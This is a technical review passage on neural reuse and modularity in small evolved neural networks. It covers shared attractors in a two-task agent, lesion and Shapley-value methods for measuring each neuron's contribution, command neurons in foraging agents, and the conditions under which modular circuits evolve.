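Sorting and balancing each need two interneurons. The multifunctional network has only two and does both tasks well, so the tasks must share both neurons. If each task had its own group of neurons, the network would need at least four.

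The weak point is the word "needs", because the minimum comes from evolutionary searches, and a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists. One interneuron might be enough, since a high output could push the body one way and a low output the other, and the neuron's connection to itself could give it some memory. A mathematical proof would settle the question, and a much more thorough search of the 18 parameters would at least make the premise safer. The counting argument also requires a single interneuron to fall short of the multifunctional agent's score of about 95%, which is slightly lower than the specialists' scores.

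Even if the minimum is right, a count doesn't measure how much each neuron contributes to each task. One interneuron might largely determine how the agent sorts objects but make only small corrections when it balances the pole. Researchers can measure such differences by lesioning neurons. This approach suits the question of how far neurons specialise, which *Neural reuse in multifunctional neural networks for control tasks* (2020) examines.

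The network's small size also made sharing almost unavoidable. Its seven sensory neurons and two motor neurons serve both tasks by design, and with only two interneurons, a successful network had to use those for both tasks too. The result is good evidence that two interneurons can be enough for two quite different tasks, but it doesn't show whether evolution would share neurons if it had some to spare.

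### The same attractors

The next test concerns the states into which the network settles when its input is held fixed. With two interneurons, we can write the condition for such a state in two lines. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the total signals that the interneurons receive from the sensory neurons. With all gains equal to 1, the network is at rest when

$$s_1 = J_1 + w_{11}\,\sigma(s_1+\theta_1) + w_{21}\,\sigma(s_2+\theta_2)$$
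$$s_2 = J_2 + w_{12}\,\sigma(s_1+\theta_1) + w_{22}\,\sigma(s_2+\theta_2)$$

Each equation describes a curve on the flat graph, and the network can rest only where the curves cross.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The biases and the connections from each neuron to itself are zero. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 2, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 1 with a weight of −2. If $J_1 = 1$ and $J_2 = -1$, the equations become

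$$s_1 = 1 - 2\,\sigma(s_2), \qquad s_2 = -1 + 2\,\sigma(s_1)$$

Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, both equations hold when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are zero. This is the only solution. A higher $s_1$ means a higher $s_2$ and therefore more inhibition of neuron 1, so the two sides of the first equation move in opposite directions and can be equal only once. If the object moves and $J_1$ rises to 2, the single resting point shifts to about $s_1 = 0.81$ and $s_2 = 0.38$.

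Candadai and Izquierdo drew the corresponding maps, called phase portraits, for the evolved agent. A phase portrait shows where the state would go from every starting point if the input stayed fixed. The starting points that lead to a given attractor form its basin of attraction. They found that the phase portraits had the same general form in both tasks, that the basins overlapped, and that some of the attractors were in exactly the same place. However, each task also involved inputs and resting states of its own.

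Part of this agreement follows from the design. The phase portrait depends only on the network's fixed parameters and its current input, so the attractor must be the same whenever both tasks deliver the same signals to the interneurons. But the comparison shows that sorting and balancing do bring the network into some of the same conditions, even though one involves falling shapes and the other a hinged pole.

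*Exploring the origins of switching dynamics in a multifunctional reservoir computer* (Flynn and Amann, 2024) describes a different and more common idea of how a multifunctional network works, in which several attractors coexist, one for each task. The network's starting state determines which task it performs, much as a ball's starting position on hilly ground determines which valley it rolls into.

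Flynn and Amann study this arrangement in reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. In one test, a single network has to trace two circles, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Success depends on how strongly the network's earlier states affect its later ones. If that influence is too weak, first one circle and then the other stops being an attractor, and the network may switch back and forth between the two movements without outside input. *Storage and selection of multiple chaotic attractors in minimal reservoir computers* (2026) extends the storage of several attractors to much simpler reservoirs.

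The agent that sorts and balances has only one attractor for any given input, so its starting state can't permanently select a task. When the object moves, the input changes, which moves the attractor.

Evolved agents often have a single resting point that shifts with sensory input. Agmon describes a simple chemotaxis agent of Beer's in which this point shifts as the chemical becomes stronger on one side of the body, making the agent turn towards that side. Agmon's own two-food agent also had one stable resting point across the range of chemical signals tested, with the nutrient levels held fixed. Changing the nutrient levels affected how the agent moved as well as which food it chose. With both nutrients high, it wandered around the whole arena, and with both low it moved in tight circles. A shifting resting point can produce many intermediate behaviours, including some that no one selected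 for.

Izquierdo and Bührmann's 2008 network performed several tasks without changing its connections, which is all that Flynn and Amann's definition of a multifunctional network requires. Flynn and Amann's date of 2021 for the first artificial one is therefore too late. The date makes better sense as the first time researchers trained a reservoir computer to hold coexisting attractors for different tasks.

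### The same activity with different behaviour

In a real trial, the attractor keeps shifting and the network's state follows it, which Agmon describes as chasing a moving equilibrium point. Two tasks could therefore share every attractor and still produce different activity, because their inputs arrive in a different order or last for different lengths of time.

Candadai and Izquierdo compared the paths that the interneurons' activity follows while the agent performs each task. The paths differ at first but later converge, and the activity is then indistinguishable between tasks, although the agent is catching a circle in one and balancing a pole in the other.

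The agent's early movements explain how this happens. In pole balancing, the agent brings the pole to the centre ray, which gives the best score. A circle in the middle of its view would cross several rays at once, so the agent moves until the circle touches only the ray at one corner, even when the circle starts directly overhead. In both tasks, the agent then has to keep one object on one ray. Candadai and Izquierdo conclude that the agent has found a general way of tracking an object along a single ray and uses it for both tasks.

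The invented network from the previous example shows why the earlier difference can disappear from the interneurons. Suppose the input stays at $J_1 = 2$ and $J_2 = -1$, and the network is started once from $s_1 = 0, s_2 = 0$ and once from $s_1 = 2, s_2 = 1$. If both neurons have the same time constant, the gap between the two states is less than a hundredth of its original size after five time constants. After that, only a very precise recording would show where the network had started. A network with one attractor per input tends to lose the traces of its past this way if the inputs remain alike for long enough.

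The activity differs in the sensory neurons, where the centre ray's neuron responds to the pole and a corner ray's neuron responds to the circle. These neurons have separate connections to the interneurons, so the weights must have evolved to give the two inputs nearly the same effect. The match therefore comes from the evolved network as well as from the objects' shapes.

The motor neurons should also do the same thing in both tasks. They receive signals only from the interneurons, so once the interneurons' activity matches, the motor outputs should match after a short lag. In what sense, then, is the behaviour different?

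The difference is in what the outputs accomplish. The same motor outputs keep a hinged pole upright in one situation and keep the agent in position to catch a circle in the other, just as the same foot pressure speeds up or slows down a car depending on the pedal. If we define behaviour as the sequence of motor outputs, the agent behaves the same way during the shared phase. Candadai and Izquierdo's claim that indistinguishable neural activity can produce completely different behaviours depends on a broader definition, which includes the object and what happens to it. That definition is reasonable for catching and balancing, but readers who have the narrower one in mind could easily find the claim more mysterious than it is.

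The cybernetician Ross Ashby held that a complete description of a system should include enough variables for its present state to determine what it does next. If the system returns to the same state and then does something different, the description is missing a variable. Agmon applies this principle to evolved agents. By this standard, a recording of the two interneurons is incomplete. The description also has to include the sensory and motor neurons, the agent's position, and the position and movement of the object. With those variables added, an agent catching a circle is no longer in the same state as one balancing a pole.

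Flynn and Amann's reservoir computer has to solve a harder version of this problem. When its two circles overlap, they share some positions, where the network must continue clockwise on one circle and anticlockwise on the other. The trained network runs without outside input, so only its internal state can preserve the difference, and this works only for a small range of training settings. The agent, by contrast, can have nearly the same interneuron activity in both tasks because the object outside it still distinguishes them.

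Not every agent with two behaviours has such a shared phase. In Agmon's two-food agent, the six interneurons followed clearly separate paths as the agent approached and ate each food. Agmon plotted the three main directions of variation, which captured 92% of the total, and the two paths occupied different regions. The separation is surprising at first, because going to one food and going to the other are functionally very similar, much more so than sorting and balancing. The nutrient sensors may be part of the reason, since they keep signalling to the interneurons which food is needed. Agmon warns against treating the separation as a general rule.

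Even in the agent that sorts and balances, the two tasks share only part of their transient dynamics. Someone who recorded the interneurons during the shared phase couldn't tell which task the agent was doing, but a recording of the whole trial would include the early phase, when the activity differs. The early phase also brings the object to the right ray, so an explanation of the shared tracking alone would leave out why a circle ends up at the corner and a pole at the centre.

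### One agent among many possible ones

Candadai and Izquierdo analysed the best multifunctional agent in detail. Other networks with two interneurons might handle both tasks differently, for example by keeping circles in the middle of the view and using several rays. By the counting argument, such an agent would still share its neurons between the tasks, but its attractors or transient dynamics might overlap less. We don't know how common the shared phase is among successful agents.

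Agmon, who also analysed a single top agent, recommends examining many solutions, including agents with different sensors and numbers of neurons. Izquierdo takes this approach with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Izquierdo runs repeated searches to collect models consistent with the known biology, then analyses the whole collection. The *Research Statement* describes two model worms that crawl in different ways. One uses receptors that sense the bending of its body and has no circuit that generates a rhythm by itself. The other uses a chain of such circuits, without feedback from bending. Because both mechanisms work, we can't tell from a model's success which one the real worm uses.

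Candadai (2021), in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, makes the same point about simulations in general, which supply hypotheses and existence proofs that researchers then have to test in living systems. A single working agent without neuromodulation is enough to show that modulation isn't always necessary for a circuit to switch between behaviours. Biologists often attribute this ability to modulation, as with the peptide that gives the crab's LPG neuron its second rhythm. Candadai and Izquierdo suggest feedback through the body and environment as another possible mechanism, which could operate alongside modulation and changes in connection strength.

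Anderson distinguishes a circuit's working from its uses. In this agent, keeping an object on one ray looks like a single working with two uses, catching and balancing. The fit is imperfect because Anderson expects a circuit to gain a new use by combining with different partner circuits. This agent has no other circuits to recruit, so the difference between the two uses has to come from the object, the pole or the circle. The example would be stronger if the two tasks were less alike, since both involve keeping track of an object overhead. Candadai and Izquierdo expect that larger networks on more complicated tasks could reuse neurons in the same ways, but one agent with two tasks can't show how often they would.

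Researchers can also study the question in an animal, *C. elegans*. The worm steers towards food both by continuously correcting its course and by a biased random walk, and a common set of interneurons handles both strategies. Izquierdo plans to model how the worm coordinates them within the shared neurons and body. The statement also describes ongoing work on simulated agents that perform between 5 and 20 tasks with one circuit and one body. With that many tasks, it should become clearer whether agents can keep finding common solutions, such as tracking an object along one ray.

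## Measuring each neuron's contribution by lesions

An agent with only two interneurons can hardly avoid using both for every task. In a larger network, a neuron may contribute a lot to one task, a little to another and nothing to a third. Researchers can measure these contributions with lesions, but the results depend on how they lesion the neuron and which other neurons are intact.

### Three control tasks for one network

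In *Neural reuse in multifunctional neural networks for control tasks*, Benson, Candadai and Izquierdo (2020) built networks that could each perform three control tasks: an inverted pendulum, a cart-pole and a one-legged walker. In the usual versions, the controller holds the pendulum upright by turning it at its pivot, and in the cart-pole task it balances a pole on a cart. The walker has to move its body forward.

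The networks are feed-forward. Signals travel from the inputs through a hidden layer of neurons to the outputs and never loop back, so the output depends only on the current input. Unlike a CTRNN, such a network has no internal state that could settle into an attractor. The walker's stepping rhythm must therefore come from changes in the network's input as the leg moves. To describe reuse in a network like this, we mainly need to know which hidden neurons matter for which task, and how much.

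Benson and colleagues found that the same hidden neurons contributed to several behaviours, but the degree of reuse varied between networks that performed the same three tasks. In one network, all the hidden neurons might matter for every task, while in another most might matter for only one. So we can't infer the degree of reuse from the tasks a network can perform. Someone who had explained one network as a set of separate parts would need a new explanation for the next.

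Unlike the agent that sorts objects and balances a pole, these networks could evidently divide the tasks among their neurons in more than one way, and some still shared more neurons between tasks than others.

### What an information lesion removes

Setting a simulated neuron's output to zero, the obvious way to lesion it, can do more damage than intended. Suppose a hidden neuron's output varies between 0.6 and 0.8 during a task, and the neuron excites a motor neuron with a weight of 5. The motor neuron then receives between 3 and 4 units of input from it, or 3.5 on average. Setting the output to zero removes all of this input, which may leave the motor neuron permanently off. The task may fail for that reason alone, even if the variation between 3 and 4 never mattered.

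Benson and colleagues used information lesions, which are meant to remove only the information in a neuron's activity. One way is to hold the neuron's output at its average. In the example, the motor neuron would still receive 3.5 units and would lose only the variation of 0.5 in either direction. Another way is to add noise to the output until it no longer depends on what the network senses.

Holding a neuron's output constant can miss what its steady output contributes. If the motor neuron works properly only with about 3.5 units of extra input, the hidden neuron helps by supplying that input, but holding its output at 0.7 does not reduce performance.

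When there are several tasks, the choice of average also matters. Suppose a neuron's output is 0.2 throughout pendulum balancing and 0.9 throughout walking. If the experimenter holds it at its average for each task, nothing changes, and the neuron appears to contribute to neither. But the network may respond differently in the two tasks because the neuron's output differs between them. Holding the neuron at 0.55, its average across both tasks, would reveal this effect.

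### Estimating contribution from activity

In a living brain, recording a neuron is usually easier than silencing it. Benson and colleagues therefore tested whether two common measures of activity could predict the results of their lesions. Neural variability measures how much a neuron's output changes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another:

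$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $X$ could be the neuron's output and $Y$ the direction in which a pole leans. The result is in bits and is zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the pole leans left and right equally often. Neuron 1 outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whichever way the pole leans. Neuron 2 outputs 0.45 when the pole leans left and 0.55 when it leans right.

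| | Variance of output | Information about the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| Neuron 2 | 0.0025 | 1 bit |

Neuron 2's output is enough to determine which way to push, whereas neuron 1's output is useless for balancing, even though neuron 1 is a hundred times more important when measured by variability. The difference between neuron 2's outputs of 0.45 and 0.55 is small, but a large outgoing weight can amplify it.

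Benson and colleagues found that mutual information estimated a neuron's contribution better than variability did. The example suggests that this is because variability includes every fluctuation, whether or not it relates to the task. It is easy to improve on variability, though, and mutual information can still be misleading in at least three ways.

First, a network may not use the information a neuron carries. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin designed a ten-neuron network with features meant to mislead this kind of analysis. When they correlated each neuron's activity with the network's performance, neuron 9 appeared to contribute a great deal, although it had no significant effect. Correlation is a cruder measure than mutual information, but both can give a high score to a neuron whose activity accompanies success without contributing to it.

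Redundancy is another problem. If two neurons both signal the lean perfectly, each carries one bit of information about it, but the agent can lose either neuron and still have the whole bit. *Shannon observables* (2025) makes this point about experiments on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which the researchers hold one neuron constant and measure the drop in accuracy. Later layers can still use everything that the other neurons carry, so the natural quantity to compare with the damage is $I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})$, the information about the answer that neuron $i$ adds when we know the outputs of all the others. This quantity is zero for either of the two redundant neurons.

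The opposite can also happen. Suppose two neurons each switch on and off at random, but their outputs match whenever the pole leans left and differ whenever it leans right. The two outputs together carry one bit of information about the lean, but neither carries any alone, so the agent loses the whole bit if it loses either neuron.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Lesions have their own problems with combinations of neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied these problems in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a network that plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network reduces each frame to six numbers. The playing network receives the numbers from two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way the shots are moving, and chooses among six actions. It has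 12 input neurons, one neuron in the middle, six output neurons and 51 connections.

Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the network with NEAT, which changes a network's layout as well as its weights. They ran 32 searches and kept the best network, which averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for human players. It scored 175 when they gave it random noise instead of the game, so only about half of its score depends on the game input.

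The researchers silenced each neuron in turn by cutting all its connections, then cut each of the 51 connections separately. The network played 8,192 games after each lesion. Silencing either of two input neurons hurt performance the most, while silencing most of the others made almost no difference. Of the single-connection cuts, removing the loop from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. But cutting all 11 of neuron 0's connections, including the loop, had hardly any effect.

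This happens because neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and the network takes whichever action has the strongest output. Input neuron −4 drives neuron 0 strongly, but the loop inhibits neuron 0 and keeps its output from being the strongest.

| Lesion | What happens |
|---|---|
| Cut only the loop | Neuron 0 becomes overactive, and the agent mostly does nothing |
| Cut only the connection from −4 | Neuron 0 stays weak, and play is normal |
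| Cut both | Neuron 0 stays weak, and play recovers |
| Silence neuron 0 completely | The agent can't choose "no action", and play hardly changes |

In the Sprague effect, a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by a first. Neuroscientists first observed it in cats, and one theory attributes it to competition between brain regions that inhibit each other. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, a few connections are enough to produce the effect, without any healing or learning after the lesion. The network evolved a loop that cancels the effect of the connection from −4, which is wasteful because removing the connection would have been simpler. There is no selection pressure to simplify a network that already scores well, so similar arrangements may be common, though a single network can't establish that.

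Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity. The lesions that disturbed them most also tended to lower the score most. This agreement could easily mislead a researcher into thinking that the single lesions had found the important parts, because both measurements came from removing one thing at a time and neither could detect the interaction between the loop and the connection from −4.

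### The Shapley value

Researchers have to lesion several components together to detect interactions. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that even simple neural systems require this. Turning the results of many combined lesions into one number for each neuron is difficult. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) does this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part.

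Imagine that every neuron is lesioned at first. We restore the neurons one at a time, in random order, and note how much the score changes when neuron $i$ returns. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of neurons that return before neuron $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the neurons in $S$ are intact. A neuron that never changes the score has a value of zero, and two neurons with interchangeable effects have equal values. All the values add up to the difference in score between the intact network and the fully lesioned one.

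Here is an example with two neurons, a and b, and two tasks:

| Intact neurons | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| b alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If we lesion neuron b in the intact network, the score falls by 0.1 on task 1 and by 1.0 on task 2, so b seems to belong to task 2.

The two neurons can be restored in only two orders. On task 1, b adds 0.9 if it returns first and 0.1 if it returns after a, so its Shapley value is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. On task 2, b adds 0.9 if it returns first and 1.0 if it returns second, so its value is 0.95. The same calculation for a gives 0.5 on task 1 and 0.05 on task 2.

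| Neuron | Cost of lesion, task 1 | Cost of lesion, task 2 | Shapley value, task 1 | Shapley value, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

According to the Shapley values, b contributes to both tasks. Lesioning b alone didn't reveal this because a can do nearly all of task 1 without b. This kind of backup hides neural reuse by making shared neurons look specialised. Double dissociations have the same problem because they also come from lesioning one part at a time.

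The Shapley values do not show how much a and b each influence performance on task 1 when both are intact. Both might act throughout the task, or b might have almost no influence until a is removed. The scores in the table, and so the Shapley values, could be the same in either case.

The same arithmetic explains the Space Invaders network. Here the two components are the loop and the connection from −4, and a simplified score is 1 for normal play and 0 for an agent that does nothing. The score is 1 with neither component, 1 with the loop alone, 0 with the connection alone and 1 with both. The loop's Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the connection's is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. In the real network, Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a high positive value for the loop and a large negative one for the connection. Cutting the connection alone had not shown that it was harmful.

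They also measured how pairs of components interact by taking the joint contribution of both and subtracting what each contributes when the other is lesioned. For a and b on task 1, this would be 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, a sign of redundancy. For the simplified loop and connection, it is 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1. A positive result means the two contribute more together than separately. The loop and connection had the strongest positive interaction in the real network.

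The number of possible lesion combinations grows quickly with the number of elements. Nineteen neurons allow 524,288 combinations, and 51 connections allow more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore estimated the values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 different combinations. They used only 100 orders for the pairs, so those results are less certain. In much larger networks, researchers often lesion clusters of neurons, subspaces or groups of language-model components instead.

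Neuron 0's Shapley value, the highest of any neuron, is harder to interpret than the results for the connections. Silencing neuron 0 also removes the harmful input from −4, and the otherwise intact network plays about as well without it. Its high value must therefore come from improving the score in many networks that lack other neurons. On average, half of the other neurons are missing when a neuron is restored, so the Shapley value largely measures a neuron's effect in badly damaged networks.

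Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the Shapley ranking as more accurate than the ranking from single lesions. That seems right for finding components whose influence depends on other components. But a single lesion directly measures what the intact network would lose without neuron 0, which is almost nothing.

### A command neuron in foraging agents

Some evolved networks spread their work less widely. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 1999) describes agents in which a single neuron switched the whole network between two behaviours.

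The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Thirty items of food lie within a 10-by-10 zone in one corner, and 250 items of poison are scattered across the whole grid. An agent has 150 steps to eat as much food and as little poison as it can. It senses its own cell and the three cells ahead, and it can tell food from poison only when standing on it. Some agents also have a sensor for their position on the grid. The networks are fully recurrent and have between 15 and 50 neurons. Every neuron except the sensory ones is either on or off at any step.

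Successful agents alternated between exploring and grazing. When exploring, they moved in straight lines and ignored items to either side. When grazing, they turned to inspect such items and stayed within a small area. To find out what controlled the switch, the researchers clamped neurons, meaning they fixed a neuron's output for the agent's whole life. In every successful agent they examined on these tasks, one neuron determined the behaviour. The agent explored when that neuron was on and grazed when it was off. They called it a command neuron, after neurons with a similar role in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals.

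The table gives averages for two agents, one without and one with a position sensor.

| Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turned towards an item at its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without position sensor** | | | |
| Normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| Always on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| Always off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |
| **With position sensor** | | | |
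| Normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| Always on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| Always off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |

Agents with the neuron always on found the food zone quickly but were slow to return after leaving it, while agents with the neuron always off were slow to find the zone but quick to return. Normal agents found the zone about as fast as those with the neuron always on, and the one with a position sensor also returned about as fast as an agent with the neuron always off. Clamping the neuron in each state is more informative than only silencing it, because it shows which behaviour goes with each state.

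When the command neuron is on, it adds its outgoing weights to the inputs of the output neurons. Suppose an item on the right sends 2 units to the neuron for turning right, which fires when its total input is above 1. If the command neuron is off, the agent turns. If it is on and its weight is −3, the total is −1 and the agent goes straight, although the connection from the sensor is the same.

These agents therefore combine specialisation with reuse. One neuron specialises in switching, while the direct connections from sensors to outputs serve both behaviours. Those connections also let the agent tell food from poison, which it could still do after every manipulation of the interneurons.

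In one agent without a position sensor, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues held each interneuron at its average activity in turn. Fitness fell significantly only when they did this to the command neuron. This doesn't show that the agent could do without the others, because most of them help to set how easily other neurons fire, and holding them at their average preserves this effect. Their joint activity also drives the command neuron's memory of when the agent last ate, so no single lesion is enough to show their importance.

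*Who Does What?* returned to three networks of this type with a method that uses combined lesions. An algorithm gives each neuron a contribution $c_i$ and finds a curve that converts the total contribution of the intact neurons into a predicted score. On 100 combinations of lesions that the algorithm had not used, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.99 for all three networks. The researchers then calculated how concentrated each network's work was:

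$$L=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the } c_i}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

$L$ is 0 if all $N$ neurons contribute equally and 1 if one neuron accounts for all of the contribution. If two of four neurons contribute half each and the others contribute nothing, $L$ is 0.25/0.433 ≈ 0.58. The three networks had values of 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so even with a command neuron, much of the performance depended on other neurons. In two of the networks, the motor neurons mattered because they sent signals back to the command neuron as part of its memory.

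Agents can also switch between behaviours without a command neuron. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid instead of a corner, some agents evolved to search along diagonals. They too seemed to alternate between behaviours, but the researchers found no single neuron responsible for the change.

### What a lesion cannot show

A lesion measures how much a task depends on a neuron, but it can't show whether the neuron does the same thing in every task that depends on it. Suppose that losing a hidden neuron halves the score on both the cart-pole and the one-legged walker. The neuron might respond to the speed of the cart in one task and the angle of the leg in the other, or it might respond to the body tipping over in both, and the damage could be identical either way. Combined lesions have the same limitation. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that a Shapley value gives the size of a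 contribution without identifying the computation behind it.

Clamping the command neurons has much the same effect in agents with and without a position sensor, but it does not reveal that the neuron depends on place in the first kind of agent and on recent eating in the second. This difference appeared when the researchers moved the food zone to the middle of the northern wall. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron still switched off around the old corner, so they grazed in the wrong place and scored almost nothing. In agents without one, the neuron switched off after each meal and came back on some steps later, so they grazed wherever they found food.

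Inferring a specialised function from selective damage is equally risky. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite an experiment by Jonas and Kording, who disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, yet none has a function specific to a game, since each carries out a simple operation that many programs can use.

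A simulated neuron's equation and weights never change, but a description of its role in behaviour in one task may not hold in another. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested such a description by replacing a neuron's output with it. For the command neuron of agents that lacked a position sensor, they used a rule with two parameters. After a meal the neuron switches off, and at each later step it switches back on with probability $p$ if the agent senses a wall and $q$ if it doesn't. They let this rule control the neuron's output in an evolved agent while the rest of the network ran as usual. With the best values of $p$ and $q$, the agent's fitness was 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. A similar test for a neuron that serves two tasks would be to derive such a rule from one task and see whether the agent can still perform the other when the rule controls the neuron.

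## When evolved networks split into modules instead

Under some conditions, networks evolve fairly separate parts instead of spreading their work over shared neurons. One of the best-known experiments alternated between two goals that combined the same sub-problems in different ways. Setzler and Izquierdo's later experiment also alternated between two goals, but those were opposites.

### Goals with shared sub-problems

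Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved logic circuits, which turn several inputs of 0 or 1 into a single 0 or 1. One pair of goals was

$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (z \text{ XOR } w)$$
$$G_2 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (z \text{ XOR } w)$$

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ. AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR when at least one is. The 16 possible inputs fall into four equal groups:

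| $x$ XOR $y$ | $z$ XOR $w$ | $G_1$ | $G_2$ | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A circuit that is perfect at $G_1$ is right on only half of the inputs when the goal becomes $G_2$. If the circuit has one part for each XOR and a third that combines their results, only the third has to change. A circuit that mixes all four inputs from the start may need changes throughout.

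Kashtan and Alon found that alternating goals of this kind produced modular circuits, while a fixed goal did not. They suggested that the alternation guides a population to a region where good solutions to both goals are close together, much like the meta-fitness regions that Setzler and Izquierdo described. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reproduced the modules and the faster evolution in a model simple enough to solve mathematically (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

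These modules are also a case of neural reuse, in the broad sense that includes reuse through further evolution. The two XOR parts work the same way when the goal changes, but they acquire a new use. Someone who has explained how they work for $G_1$ doesn't have to explain it again for $G_2$.

Alternating goals do not always lead to modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) reports that, in a model of gene networks, modularity did not evolve under any settings when the entire target pattern alternated. It also did not evolve when only half of the pattern alternated. By contrast, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, obtained modules without alternation by requiring a single gene network to produce several partly overlapping patterns. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution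 of modularity* (2018) reports that requiring two patterns raises modularity more in networks with fewer connections.

### The modularity score Q

To measure how modular a network's wiring is, researchers usually divide its neurons into groups and compare the proportion of connections inside the groups with the proportion expected by chance:

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

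Here $L$ is the total number of connections, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of connection ends in that group. A program searches for the division with the highest $Q$, and that value becomes the network's score. This version ignores the direction of connections, but a version for directed networks counts incoming and outgoing ends separately.

Take six neurons that form two triangles, with a single connection between the triangles. There are seven connections in all, and each triangle has three internal connections and seven ends, so

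$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.36$$

If every neuron connects to every other, only six of the 15 connections are inside the two groups, so the same division gives 6/15 − 1/2 = −0.1. Leaving all six neurons in one group gives zero, the best possible score for that network.

$Q$ describes only wiring, so the groups it identifies may not do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained a network of two groups of 100 neurons, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit, and the only information it needed from the other group was whether that group's digit was odd or even.

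If the network has a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the groups, then $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)/(1+p)$, so $Q$ cannot exceed 0.5. At $Q = 0.35$, with about 18% of the possible connections present, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the three measures Béna and Goodman used, specialisation began to rise only above $Q = 0.49$, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction are present. On the third, it rose substantially from about $Q = 0.4$. The thresholds may differ in other networks, but a claim that a network has modules should rest on a test of what its groups do as well as on $Q$.

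### A cost for connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed that modules can evolve even when the goal never changes. Nervous systems have to build, maintain and supply energy to their connections. Clune and colleagues tested whether selection to reduce these demands would produce modules as a side effect.

Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the task was to determine whether both sides contained one. The networks were feed-forward, with at most 14 hidden neurons in three layers. The researchers ran 50 searches that selected for performance alone and 50 that also selected for low connection cost. Each search lasted 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000. The cost was the sum of the squared connection lengths, and selection took it into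 account only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more.

They then took networks that had reached a perfect score on one question and tested how quickly they adapted to another. The question changed from whether both sides contained an object to whether either side did, or the reverse.

| Result | Performance alone | With connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median proportion of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
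| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a neuron that gave perfect answers for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to change from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to change from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The neurons that gave perfect answers for one side are the best evidence of functional modules, because they show what a part of the network computes. But even with the cost, most runs did not produce a pair of these neurons.

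Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. Some networks with perfect performance were modular and others were not, so selection for performance alone would not favour modules. The perfect performers with the lowest connection cost were modular. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not produce modules, so the effect depended on selection against connection cost.

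The task was easy to divide, since the two sides had separate inputs and the network could judge each side independently. The cost also raised $Q$, though by less, on a task that needed information from all eight pixels. Some of the increase therefore comes from economical wiring and doesn't depend on having separate sub-problems for modules to solve.

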